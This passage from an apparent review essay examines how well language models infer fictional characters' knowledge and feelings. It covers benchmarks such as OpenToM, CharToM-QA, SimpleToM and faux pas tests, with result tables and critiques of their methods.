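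The neutral questions have a separate problem, because nobody defined "neutral". The annotators were graduate students who received no instructions beyond the text that the models also saw. In one plot, Mason and Samuel both hate grapes, and the inconsiderate Mason gets rid of some by taking them to a neighbour's house. Samuel might be glad that they are gone, or he might not care. A model that separates "neutral" from the other answers differently than three students did will lose points even if it uses no hidden information. This could account for much of the low recall on neutral attitudes. It poorly explains why models call a positive attitude negative, since that error skips the middle answer.

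The wording of the stories may matter as much as the personalities. The researchers searched for words such as "thoughtful", "gesture" and "kindness" to find sentences that gave the attitude away. Yet one of their published examples says that Genesis, who moves a watermelon to the kitchen counter for her friend Felix, has a "thoughtful plan" and is pleased with her "kind gesture". A model could get that story right by matching the tone of the text. If many stories about considerate movers contain such phrases, models will easily identify the positive attitudes in them, and will mostly miss positive attitudes in stories about unkind movers. The models would still be guessing from a misleading cue, but that cue would be the narrator's tone, and the personality label would matter less than the analysis suggests.

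The observer is also probably not always as ignorant as the diagram implies. Genesis and Felix are best friends, so Felix presumably knows that she is thoughtful. In another story, the mover is "often noted for his considerate nature", which suggests that the people around him know he is considerate. In real life, someone who sees a considerate friend walk off with his favourite thing may well wonder whether she has a good reason. If Sam knew Amy well, "neutral" or "puzzled" would be a sensible answer, and using her personality would be good theory of mind. The objection does not apply to Amy's intention in this story, which is private and rests on a mistake.

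A cleaner test would change only the mover's personality in a story, keeping the action and the observer's preference the same. A model that follows the diagram would give the same answer both times. Xu and colleagues compared errors across different stories, where personality, intention, wording and action all vary together. Their results are good evidence that the models of 2023 relied on something other than the observer's point of view, but weaker evidence that personality misled them.

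### Whether newer models keep track of what each character knows

Several studies from 2026 test whether models can separate the information available to a character from everything else in the text, a more general ability that the attitude questions depend on. Most of these studies ask about beliefs, actions or speech, so they provide only indirect evidence about feelings. A model that attributes knowledge to a character who lacks it will probably also attribute the feelings that knowledge would cause.

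*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) examined what models record about each character as well as their final answers. It tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models, on 895 short stories from an earlier benchmark, ToMBench. The models first listed the facts of each story and the beliefs of each character. They then labelled 22,343 such statements from a reference list, for instance by whether each was true and whether the knowledge was private, shared or public.

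The models were much better at listing facts than at identifying who believed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 78% on the facts of the story and 53% on first-order beliefs, and Mistral Small had 86% and 42%. All nine models tested on this part showed a gap in the same direction. The researchers left out GPT-5 because they used it to mark the answers. In the labelling task, the models correctly identified who had access to a piece of information 56% to 75% of the time, with GPT-5 at 67%. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 50% of the time.

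The researchers also found that some models answered every multiple-choice question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while she was away. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, showed the opposite pattern, ranking second at listing facts and beliefs but ninth on the multiple-choice questions.

The gap between facts and beliefs is probably smaller than the figures suggest. A model can copy facts from the text, but it has to choose which of a character's many beliefs to list, and a reasonable choice may differ from the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, which had an F1 of only 73% when Bawatneh and colleagues compared them with human lists for 21 stories. Scores also rose by 14 to 19 percentage points when Llama 3.3 did the marking instead of GPT-5, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

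Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* They wrote 500 questions about short passages, averaging 93 words, in which the narrator mentions something important that the character cannot know. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Out of Mark's sight, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark calls the dog, who does not come back. The question is whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911 to save the injured person.

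Mark will look for his dog, because he does not know about the injured person. In a second task, the models read 1,000 longer stories and decided whether a character acts on knowledge that he or she could not have. Half of the stories contained such a mistake. These are some of the results:

| | Next action | Spotting impossible knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 76% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 69% | 68% |
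| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 51% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

On the first task, the best model scored 69%, which is closer to guessing than to the human score of 92%. The open models that Yang and colleagues tested, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, scored between 47% and 57%. The gap between people and the best model was smaller on the second task. The human scores come from two undergraduates and 50 questions per task, so the second task's difference between 76% and 68% could easily be chance, but the first task's difference is too large to be.

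In Mark's story, as in Sam's, the narrator gives the reader a striking fact that the character doesn't know, and the wrong answer is the one that would make sense if he knew it. Mark would be alarmed if he had just learned of the bleeding stranger, but he is at most a little worried about his dog. A model that predicts he will call 911 would probably also get his feelings wrong.

A more charitable reading of the models' mistakes is that some models may have predicted where the plot was going instead of what Mark would do at that moment. Writers usually mention a bleeding stranger for a reason, so a reader who asks what happens next may reasonably expect Mark to find the person and get help. The human participants had the same instructions and mostly did not read the question that way, but they may have taken "next" more literally.

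The researchers also told the models to pay attention to what each character knows. This raised scores on the first task by an average of 14.8 percentage points, and the best model reached 85%. So part of the problem is that models do not consider a character's knowledge unless prompted. But the correct answer in this task is always the action of someone who does not know the hidden fact, so a model that took the instruction as a hint to assume ignorance would improve without tracking what the character knows. Matching stories in which Mark does see the injured person would have ruled this out.

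*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) includes controls of this kind and tests some of the newest models. Each model speaks as a character in a game, and its input includes things the character cannot hear or understand. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who does not know Spanish, what they said. Every scene has a twin with a different hidden fact. Zhang counts how often the reply mentions its own scene's fact and subtracts how often it mentions the twin's fact, which removes lucky guesses. In the control scenes, the character can hear and understand the speech and is free to repeat it.

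Eleven open models often leaked information from speech that the character could not hear or understand. The net rate was 67 percentage points for foreign speech when the input listed only the languages the character knew, and 72 percentage points for speech that the input marked as inaudible. Most of these models answered correctly when asked separately what the character could hear or understand. In one reply, the character says that he can't understand a word, then mentions the parking lot that the speakers were talking about.

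The leading closed models produced very different results. In the main test, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. They repeated the speech in about 99% of the control scenes, so they were not just refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with up to 36 points at its lowest reasoning setting. With more reasoning, its rate in one condition fell from 26 points to 3.

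This low leakage was less robust in two of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly leaked when Zhang laid out the scenes in a second way, but changing the prompt, character description, scene layout and question to those of the first format raised their leakage rates to 21 and 13 points, respectively. The other four closed models stayed at or below 1 point.

These results do not contradict the low scores on Mark's story, because the models are newer and the task is easier in one important way. Zhang's scenes state what the character can hear or which languages he knows, whereas a reader of Mark's story has to infer from the trees and the distance that Mark cannot see the injured person. Ordinary fiction is usually more like Mark's story. The newest closed models have shown that they can respect the limits of what a character perceives or understands when the text states those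 limits.

Zhang suggests that the leaks come from training on novels, which often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what a character failed to notice. A model trained on them learns to continue a scene from the position of someone who knows everything. The experiments give this some support, since the open models leaked only about 6 points less when they wrote the character's line as the scene's author than when they played the character. The study did not examine the models' internals, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

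Of these newer tests, only *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes direct questions about feelings. It contains 1,922 questions about 258 video clips of people interacting. In one clip, a wife sees a forged medical report saying that her husband is infertile, and the husband realises that she believes it. He should then think that she feels wronged. Later, he sees her find the real report and should expect her to feel disbelief and guilt. A model that uses the later scene to answer a question about the earlier moment will get the feeling wrong.

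GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, correctly answered 52% of the multiple-choice questions that depend on what one person believes about another's feelings. People correctly answered 85% of a sample of these questions, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. On questions about a single person's state of mind, motives or character, GPT-5.5 scored about 72%, while people scored above 90% on each of these types.

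Some of the questions come in pairs, one about the moment before a revelation and one about the moment after. Models more often got only the second question right than only the first. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that models answer from an all-knowing perspective. It could also mean that the later questions are easier, because by then the misunderstanding has largely cleared up. But in the written reasoning of two open Qwen models, the most common type of error on the "before" questions was using information that emerged only later, which supports Hu and colleagues' interpretation.

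It is hard to say how much of the gap would remain in a written story, because the models received 64 still frames from each clip and, in the main test, no dialogue. Adding subtitles raised GPT-5.5's score on the harder questions to 57%, so the missing dialogue explains some of its errors, but it still scored far below people.

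## The view that models lack the background a reader of the whole book has

Most of the stories in the tests above take about a minute to read, and models can do very well on such short texts. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) also reports that models inferred emotional states from the meaning of people's words at least as accurately as human judges. People who hold the third view can accept these results, but they argue that a short scene leaves out most of what we use to understand one another. If we know that a friend hates surprises and turns polite when she is angry, we interpret her smile at a surprise party differently from a stranger's. A reader builds the same kind of knowledge about a character over several hundred pages.

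Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this argument on people and models in *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*. Their benchmark, CharToM-QA, has 1,035 questions about 150 characters in 20 classic novels, including *Madame Bovary*, *Crime and Punishment* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

### Questions built from readers' notes

Researchers who invent a story decide what the character wants and sees, so they can decide what the right answer is. They can't do that for a character from an existing novel, such as Emma Bovary, so Zhou and colleagues relied on notes that users of reading apps had attached to passages in the novels. GPT-4o picked out notes that described a character's belief, intention, emotion or desire. Two annotators who knew the books checked 100 of these notes and judged 80 accurate, 13 open to interpretation but consistent with the book, and 7 inappropriate.

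Annotators with a background in literature then marked the words in each note that described the character's state of mind. GPT-4o rewrote those words as a full sentence, which became the correct answer. It also proposed questions to go with that answer, and the annotators chose the best one.

The benchmark comes in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, the model picks one of four options. In the free-answer form, it writes a sentence, and GPT-4o checks how many key points of the correct answer the sentence covers and whether it contains a mistake. The researchers tested six models on all the questions, and GPT-4o did best overall. These are its results in English when it also saw about 2,000 tokens of the surrounding text (a token is a word or part of a word, so this is a few pages):

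| Question about | Number of questions | Multiple choice correct | Key points covered | Free answers with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 201 | 54.7% | 44.4% | 51.7% |
| Intention | 220 | 51.4% | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| Emotion | 463 | 51.8% | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Desire | 151 | 55.0% | 52.8% | 47.7% |

Guessing would get 25% on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o did slightly worse with intention than with emotion on two of the three measures in English and on all three in Chinese.

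One of the intention questions, from Balzac's *Father Goriot*, is why Vautrin serves wine to Eugène and old Goriot before himself. At dinner he fills their glasses, pours himself a few drops and declares the wine corked. According to the answer key, he is flattering them so that his "business" does not fall through. GPT-4o chose the option that he wants to see how they react to the wine before involving them in more secret plans. The extract does not explain the business, so knowing the book should help with a question like this.

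However, the answer key misses that Vautrin has drugged the wine to stop Eugène from warning the victim of a duel that Vautrin arranged. A note in a reading app is one reader's interpretation, so a model can lose a point for disagreeing with a poor interpretation.

### How much it helps people to have read the novel

To compare models with people, Zhou and colleagues took 150 multiple-choice questions about five of the novels and recruited eight participants who had or were working towards a PhD. Each question went to one participant who had read the novel and one who had not. Each participant answered equal numbers of questions about novels they had and had not read, so the comparison is not simply between keen readers and other people. Participants first answered from a minimal extract, and could change their answer after seeing about 2,000 tokens of surrounding text.

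GPT-4o answered the same questions, as did OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models that produce a long internal chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers marked 104 of the questions as "indirect", meaning the answer does not appear in the passage in any wording. The test was in Chinese.

| | All, minimal extract | All, 2,000 tokens | Indirect, minimal extract | Indirect, 2,000 tokens |
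|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who had read the novel | 59.3% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 60.6% |
| People who had not | 41.3% | 48.7% | 33.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% | 46.2% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% | 50.4% | 40.2% |

With the longer extract, people who knew the novel scored between 13 and 20 points higher than the models. Across all the questions, they scored 13 points higher than people who did not know the novel when given the longer extract, and 18 points higher when given the minimal one. Zhou and colleagues put the benefit of having read the book at about 21 points, which fits the results for the indirect questions with the minimal extract.

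On the 46 questions whose answer does appear in the passage, people who had read the novel got 30 right with the longer text and people who hadn't read it got 31, working back from the percentages. So knowing the book helped with indirect questions but made no visible difference to these, as the view predicts. DeepSeek-R1 also got about 31 of the 46 right, which is as good as people did, but it fell well behind the novel's readers on the indirect questions.

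The evidence about people is therefore fairly good for such a small study. I put less weight on the size of the gap between people and models, for two reasons.

One possible explanation for the gap is chance, since only one person from each group answered each question. With the minimal extract, DeepSeek-R1 got eight fewer questions right than the novel's readers, which could easily be luck. With the longer text, it got 20 fewer right and GPT-4o got 30 fewer.

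The other reason is that GPT-4o wrote the wrong options and could draw on mistakes that models had made in the free-answer form. Some of the options were therefore built from errors that models are prone to. People had no comparable disadvantage, so the gap is probably larger than it would be if the wrong options had been chosen another way.

People also improved with more text, while all three models got worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models struggle to connect one paragraph with another. But the drop was 8 questions for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for o1, and it does not appear consistently in the full benchmark. Across all 1,035 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy with the extra text rose from about 52% to 53% in Chinese and fell from about 54% to 53% in English. The extra text did reduce mistakes in the free-form answers. In English, the share of GPT-4o's answers about emotions that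 contained a mistake fell from 69% to 61%. So GPT-4o made some use of the extra text, but it rarely helped the model pick the right option.

### Whether feelings depend on a character's history

The human scores combine all four kinds of question, so they do not show how much having read the novel helps with questions about feelings. The only evidence on this comes from Zhou and colleagues, who examined DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning on 100 randomly chosen questions. For 76 of them, the model began by recalling the character's background or relevant earlier events. Three-quarters of the other 24 questions were about emotions. If the sample had the same mix of questions as the whole benchmark, the model skipped this step for about 40% of emotion questions and 11% of the rest.

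The researchers had expected this, reasoning that emotions are often temporary and so depend less on the whole story. That is plausible for a character who jumps at a loud noise, but less convincing for many of the feelings that novels are about, because even a brief emotion can depend on events much earlier in the story. When Elizabeth Bennet runs into Darcy at Pemberley in *Pride and Prejudice*, her embarrassment is sudden, but a reader can fully understand it only by knowing that she has refused his proposal and has since learned that she misjudged him. This is what we should expect on an appraisal account, since the emotion depends on goals and expectations that an author may have established many chapters earlier. *EvolvTrip* (2025) bases its questions about emotions on summaries of the earlier plot as well as the current scene.

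DeepSeek-R1's behaviour also doesn't show that the background was unnecessary, because the model may have skipped it on some emotion questions where it was needed and got them wrong as a result. One would have to compare its accuracy on emotion questions with and without the recalled background to find out.

### Memory of famous novels

The same 76 cases weaken the claim that models lack background, because DeepSeek-R1 had some of it and recalled it without being asked. The novels are in the public domain, and models have learned from the texts and from a great deal of commentary on them. This probably explains why all three models did better than people who had not read the novel when both saw only the minimal extract. The models seem either to remember the book in too little detail or to be unable to apply what they remember to the scene.

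Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell why the models' scores stayed flat when they were given more text. The models may be bad at using context, or they may answer largely from memory of the novels and reviews, in which case a few extra pages would add little.

One way to separate them is to make the book harder to recognise. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, replaced characters' names with names from another culture, so that Sheldon from an American sitcom might become Jie Zhang. Human accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the questions had not become harder in themselves. For models, the effect depended on the task:

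| Task | Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing who is speaking in a TV script | GPT-4o | 78.2% | 32.0% |
| Judging personality in novels | GPT-4o | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Judging personality in novels | Llama 3.3 | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| Judging personality in novels | DeepSeek V3 | 44.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o evidently relied heavily on its memory of the scripts to identify speakers. But its judgements of personality, which are closer to the questions in CharToM-QA, hardly changed. This suggests that memory of the exact text matters less for questions about a character's inner life, although Llama 3.3 lost 16 points. Even with new names, a model could still recognise a famous novel such as *Madame Bovary* from its events and remember what critics have written about the heroine.

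Another approach is to test whether a model does better when given the whole novel than it does from memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 25 classics, seven of which are also in CharToM-QA. Each model summarised each book five times from memory and five times from the full text, with an instruction to ignore any prior knowledge of the book. The two models then judged which summaries were more complete, and usually chose those written from the full text. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book, the summary from memory won nearly every comparison under some pairings of summariser and judge. The researchers suspect that the models lost track of material in the middle of the text.

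Writing a complete plot summary is very different from understanding the count's feelings. But the result still matters for this view, because it means a model can have every page of a character's history available and use it less well than what it remembers.

### Newer models and whole works of fiction

In Zhou's study, participants who had read the book compared the scene with hundreds of pages they remembered, while the models had only a few pages and whatever they retained from training. Many current models can take in a full novel at once, so the practical question is whether they can use it. Recent or unpublished fiction is the best test of this because the model cannot have learned the plot beforehand.

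In 2024, models mostly lacked the background that a reader of the whole book has. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) tested them on pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, that readers had written about 67 recently published novels. A model earned credit only if it labelled both claims correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, the best of ten models, scored 55.8%, while human readers found the task easy.

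In one example from the benchmark, called NoCha, a model has to judge a claim about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. Nusis cannot discover what kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her skill at such work, because the object is actually a cure for a poison. To judge the claim properly, the model has to connect her failure with that fact.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 models with questions on full-length novels. Most still struggled with the length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Giving a model the whole book could also work much better than giving it only relevant passages found by searching. This fits the idea that what a reader knows about a character is spread across the story and is hard to find by searching for one scene.

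In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared summaries of 150 novels by nine models with those on Wikipedia. They matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described, which shows what parts of the book the summariser considered important. The models used the text when they had it. On average, their summaries skipped 42% of chapters when the models had only the title and author, and 27% when they had the full novel. GPT-5.4's summaries skipped 17% across all conditions, fewer than the 22% that the human summaries skipped.

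The models also gave too much weight to endings. On a scale from 0 (the start of a novel) to 1 (the end), the average position of the material was 0.54 in the human summaries and 0.57 in those by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, but it grew when the models had the full text, and larger models tended to show it more. This could affect how a model interprets characters' feelings if it reads early scenes in light of the ending, much as some models in the previous section attributed later knowledge to a character. Summaries cannot show whether models do this, and the emphasis on endings may only be a habit of summary writing.

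Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *LitVISTA* found that GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini models failed to form an integrated picture of how a literary narrative fits together, even when the researchers marked the key events for them. Longer reasoning had mixed and often limited benefits. *NarrativeWorldBench* tested 21 models on serial audio dramas. The leading closed models had F1 scores of about 0.8 for identifying plot developments, but these fell by 0.20 over 200 episodes. That is far longer than a typical novel, so the result is more useful for finding the models' limits than for predicting how they would handle *Jane Eyre*.

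These results suggest that the best models have become better at following a whole novel, although the tests differ too much to measure the improvement. A current model given the full text of *Father Goriot* would probably score higher than the 42% that GPT-4o scored with a few pages. But none of these 2026 studies measures how well models work out characters' feelings, so they cannot show whether human readers still have an advantage there. A model might recall every event in Elizabeth's acquaintance with Darcy and still misjudge what she feels when she sees him.

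Direct tests are scarce partly because existing benchmarks favour questions with one correct answer, such as who did what, whereas questions about a character's emotions often have several. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) reviewed 78 benchmarks and estimated that they cover well only 27% of the tasks involved in understanding narrative. Testing models on unpublished fiction also requires finding people who know the story. In a study described in Columbia Engineering's *Can AI Understand Literature*, writers contributed unpublished short stories and judged the models' summaries of them. This avoids the problem of models remembering published stories, but the study used older models (GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2), and the task was again to summarise.

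Fiction.liveBench comes closer to what is needed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for amateur writers. The questions require both theory of mind and a grasp of the order of events. Models answer them using versions of each story that range from a very short summary to the original, so a drop in the score shows how much worse they do with longer texts. But the score does not measure understanding of feelings separately from understanding of chronology, and the shorter versions keep the details that matter. A reader of a novel has to notice such details before knowing that they will explain how a character feels 200 pages later.

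## Do models lack social commonsense, or fail to apply it?

Social commonsense is knowledge of how people are likely to react to events they know about. A reader uses it to infer that Sally will be annoyed when she finds her marble in Anne's box.

A model that gets a character's feelings wrong may lack the relevant social knowledge, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. Researchers can tell which by asking the model about the knowledge directly and then asking a question whose answer depends on it, but the early tests did not do this.

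### Early models and everyday reactions

In *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers describe the characters' motives and emotions in 15,000 short stories. For each line of a story, the workers wrote how each character would feel, including characters the line does not mention. For example, if an instructor throws a chair, the players will be afraid, even if the line mentions only the instructor. For a third of the stories, the workers also rated eight basic emotions, such as joy, fear and anger.

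The researchers then trained several small neural networks to predict these emotions. The best had an F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.17 for random guessing. A score near 1 was not realistic because the workers often disagreed, mostly about which of several similar emotions applied.

In one of the stories, a man's flight is cancelled. A network given only the current sentence predicted the same reaction for the man, his wife and the pilot. When it was also given the earlier sentences about each character, it correctly predicted that the couple would be sad and that the pilot would not react. The first version may have learned that cancelled flights upset passengers, but it did not have the information to identify the passengers.

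*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) tests this kind of everyday knowledge with 37,588 multiple-choice questions, about a fifth of which ask how someone would feel. In one, Alex beats Aubrey, who is older and stronger, at arm wrestling. The correct answer is that Alex would feel boastful, but BERT-large, the best model in the study, chose an answer that fits the loser. Overall, it scored 64.5%, compared with 84.4% for people and 33.3% for guessing.

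Many of the wrong options are correct answers to a different question about the same event. If Alex has spilled a meal on the floor, "have slippery hands" makes sense as something that came before, but not as what Alex will want to do next. The researchers hoped this would stop models from picking whichever option sounded most like a right answer. It only partly worked, since BERT-large still got 45.5% of the development questions right without seeing the situation or the question.

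GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, did no better. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) found that it scored only 55% on SocialIQA, even with 35 worked examples in the prompt. (BERT-large had trained on more than 33,000.) GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher on questions about the main character than on questions about anyone else. In one example, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 answered that she will want to save up for a vacation, a sensible guess about Aubrey. As with the arm wrestlers, the model produced a plausible reaction but attributed it to the wrong person.

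The researchers suggested that text is a poor source of social commonsense, because writers leave out what their readers already know and usually concentrate on one main character. They doubted that making models larger would be enough. However, their paper also reports that PaLM, a larger model from Google, scored 73%, which is some evidence against that doubt. The near-human results on appraisal stories, described earlier, suggest that later models learned much of what GPT-3 was missing. Those results don't show that size alone was responsible, because the developers had also changed the training.

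*Beyond Confidence* (2026) still includes SocialIQA among its tasks, but we can no longer learn much about the best models from it. By 2021, a model trained on SocialIQA's questions had reached 83%, about the same as people. People disagree with the answer key on roughly one question in six, so a model that scored 95% would partly have learned the preferences of the people who wrote and checked the questions.

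### Taking things from someone else's backpack

One question in the OpenToM benchmark depends on the norm against taking things from someone else's backpack without permission. In the story about the rubber duck, Xu and colleagues also ask how the duck's accessibility has changed from Sam's point of view after he sees Amy put it in her backpack. The correct answer is "less accessible" because of this norm, even though the backpack may be well within his reach.

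GPT-4-Turbo's macro F1 on the first-order accessibility questions rose from 0.633 to 0.790 with a prompt to reason step by step. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model can reason with social commonsense and that the other models are lacking in this respect.

Another set of OpenToM questions casts doubt on the second part of that conclusion. These ask whether a container has become fuller or emptier from a character's point of view. To answer, a model has to work out what the character saw, as it does for accessibility, but it does not need to know any manners. These are the first-order results for both types of question:

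| Model | Accessibility | Fullness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | 0.790 | 0.883 |
| Mixtral | 0.509 | 0.598 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.506 | 0.506 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.474 | 0.476 |
| Random guessing | 0.354 | 0.336 |

If models mainly lacked the norm about other people's bags, they should do much worse on accessibility than on fullness. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 did about equally badly on both. Mixtral scored 0.09 lower on accessibility, as did GPT-4-Turbo when it reasoned step by step, so the norm may account for some of their lost points. But on second-order questions with the plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo did better on accessibility (0.666) than on fullness (0.557). Most of the lost points therefore probably have little to do with the norm.

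I would not draw strong conclusions from small differences here, because the average covers many kinds of move. In some stories, a character moves the object to a kitchen counter, where no norm stops anyone from taking it. A model could do well on those stories and still not understand that people shouldn't take things from someone else's backpack. Telling each story twice, once with Amy's backpack and once with a shared basket, would show whether it understands this.

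### Hurting someone without meaning to

In a faux pas, someone says something hurtful without realising it. A guest might tell her hosts that she likes all cakes except apple pie, not knowing that they have just baked one for her. To understand the scene, a reader needs social commonsense to see that the hosts will be hurt, and also has to infer that the guest doesn't know about the pie. Psychologists developed the faux pas test for children, who find it harder than the Sally-Anne test.

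*How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023) tests 14 models on FauxPas-EAI, a set made up of the ten faux pas stories from the original test and ten control stories in which nobody says anything wrong. Each story has a comprehension question and three others: whether someone said something they should not have, what it was, and whether the speaker knew or remembered the relevant fact. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers all four questions correctly.

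The best models, two versions of Google's Flan-T5, got four of the ten faux pas stories right, while ChatGPT and GPT-3 got three. Children aged nine to eleven average 8.2. Ten stories are too few to rank the models reliably, but the gap between them and the children is large.

ChatGPT's individual answers were better than its final score suggests. It got all ten comprehension questions right and seven of the ten questions about what the speaker knew. It identified only six of the ten faux pas, but never reported one in a control story. Excessive caution could explain that pattern. If so, the caution persisted even though ChatGPT was told to answer just yes or no and, in case of doubt, to give the most probable answer.

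When ChatGPT could answer the first question freely, 18 of its 20 replies contained the correct answer, but all 20 hedged. Shapira and colleagues warn that people tend to read understanding into such fluent replies, which can include both the right answer and a persuasive case for the wrong one.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative faux pas study. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B 15 times each and compared them with 51 people. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

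GPT-4 did clearly worse than the human participants on this question, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. LLaMA2-70B did better than the participants, with a perfect score in all but one of its runs, even though it was the weakest of the three models on the other tests.

Both GPT models correctly answered that the victim would feel hurt or insulted, and sometimes explained why. Their mistakes were about the speaker's knowledge. They hardly ever claimed that the speaker knew (2 of 349 responses). Nearly all their wrong answers were that the story did not give enough information to be sure, which is literally true, because nothing in the story rules out that Lisa knew about the curtains and was being rude.

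The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might generate several possibilities but be unable to rank them. Or it might be able to identify the most likely one but be too cautious to commit to it. They then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 answered every question correctly, and GPT-3.5 also improved. This supports the third explanation, at least for GPT-4, because changing the wording should not have produced a perfect score if the model could not make the inference or rank the possibilities.

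The right answer to the reworded question is always "did not know", so a model that assumes everyone is ignorant would also get a perfect score. LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score seems to have come from something like that. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2-70B's apparent superiority turned out to be illusory, and they suggest that the model was biased towards attributing ignorance. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) had already warned against testing models with psychological tests designed for people.

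Later results are better for GPT-4. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), it got 92% of the available points on a faux pas test in both English and German, close to the 95% that neurotypical adults got. GPT-3.5, which had failed almost completely in Strachan's study, got 84% in English and 80% in German. But the two studies scored answers differently. The 2026 study gave up to six points per story, so a model that hedged about the speaker's knowledge could still get most of them. Strachan and colleagues counted only the answer about the speaker's knowledge.

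*ToMBench* (2024), which used multiple-choice questions, also found relatively high accuracy on faux pas. GPT-4 scored 75.3% across all of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 85.4% for people, so faux pas no longer stood out as its particular weakness. None of these studies covers the leading models of 2026.

### Knowing that Mary is unaware, and using it

Caution cannot explain the results of another benchmark, *SimpleToM*, in which models are asked directly what a character knows and then tested on whether they use the answer. To build it, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept only the 1,147 that three human checkers all judged valid. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story does not mention what she sees or thinks, so the reader has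 to know that she cannot see the chips through the can.

There are three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

She is not aware of the mould, so she will pay, and that is perfectly reasonable. *SimpleToM* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, with results for 21 models that include GPT-5. Here are six of them:

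| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

All six models, including GPT-5, almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but they did much worse when they had to predict or judge what the character did. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. GPT-4o gave the wrong judgement in 85% of the stories, so it must have favoured the wrong answer, presumably because buying mouldy chips sounds unreasonable to anyone who knows about the mould.

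Gu and colleagues then tried several ways of helping three of the models. Asking them to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Telling them to think step by step helped in most cases, but reminding them of their own answer to the awareness question helped far more with predicting actions:

| Question and prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action, plain | 49.5% | 58.2% | 67.0% |
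| Next action, step by step | 62.8% | 57.2% | 77.2% |
| Next action, with reminder | 82.8% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Judgement, plain | 15.3% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| Judgement, step by step | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Judgement, with reminder | 42.2% | 25.8% | 84.1% |

When reminded of its own earlier answer, Claude was right 97% of the time. The reminder added no new information, so Claude evidently already had the knowledge to predict what an unaware shopper would do. This is the best evidence that models can have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it.

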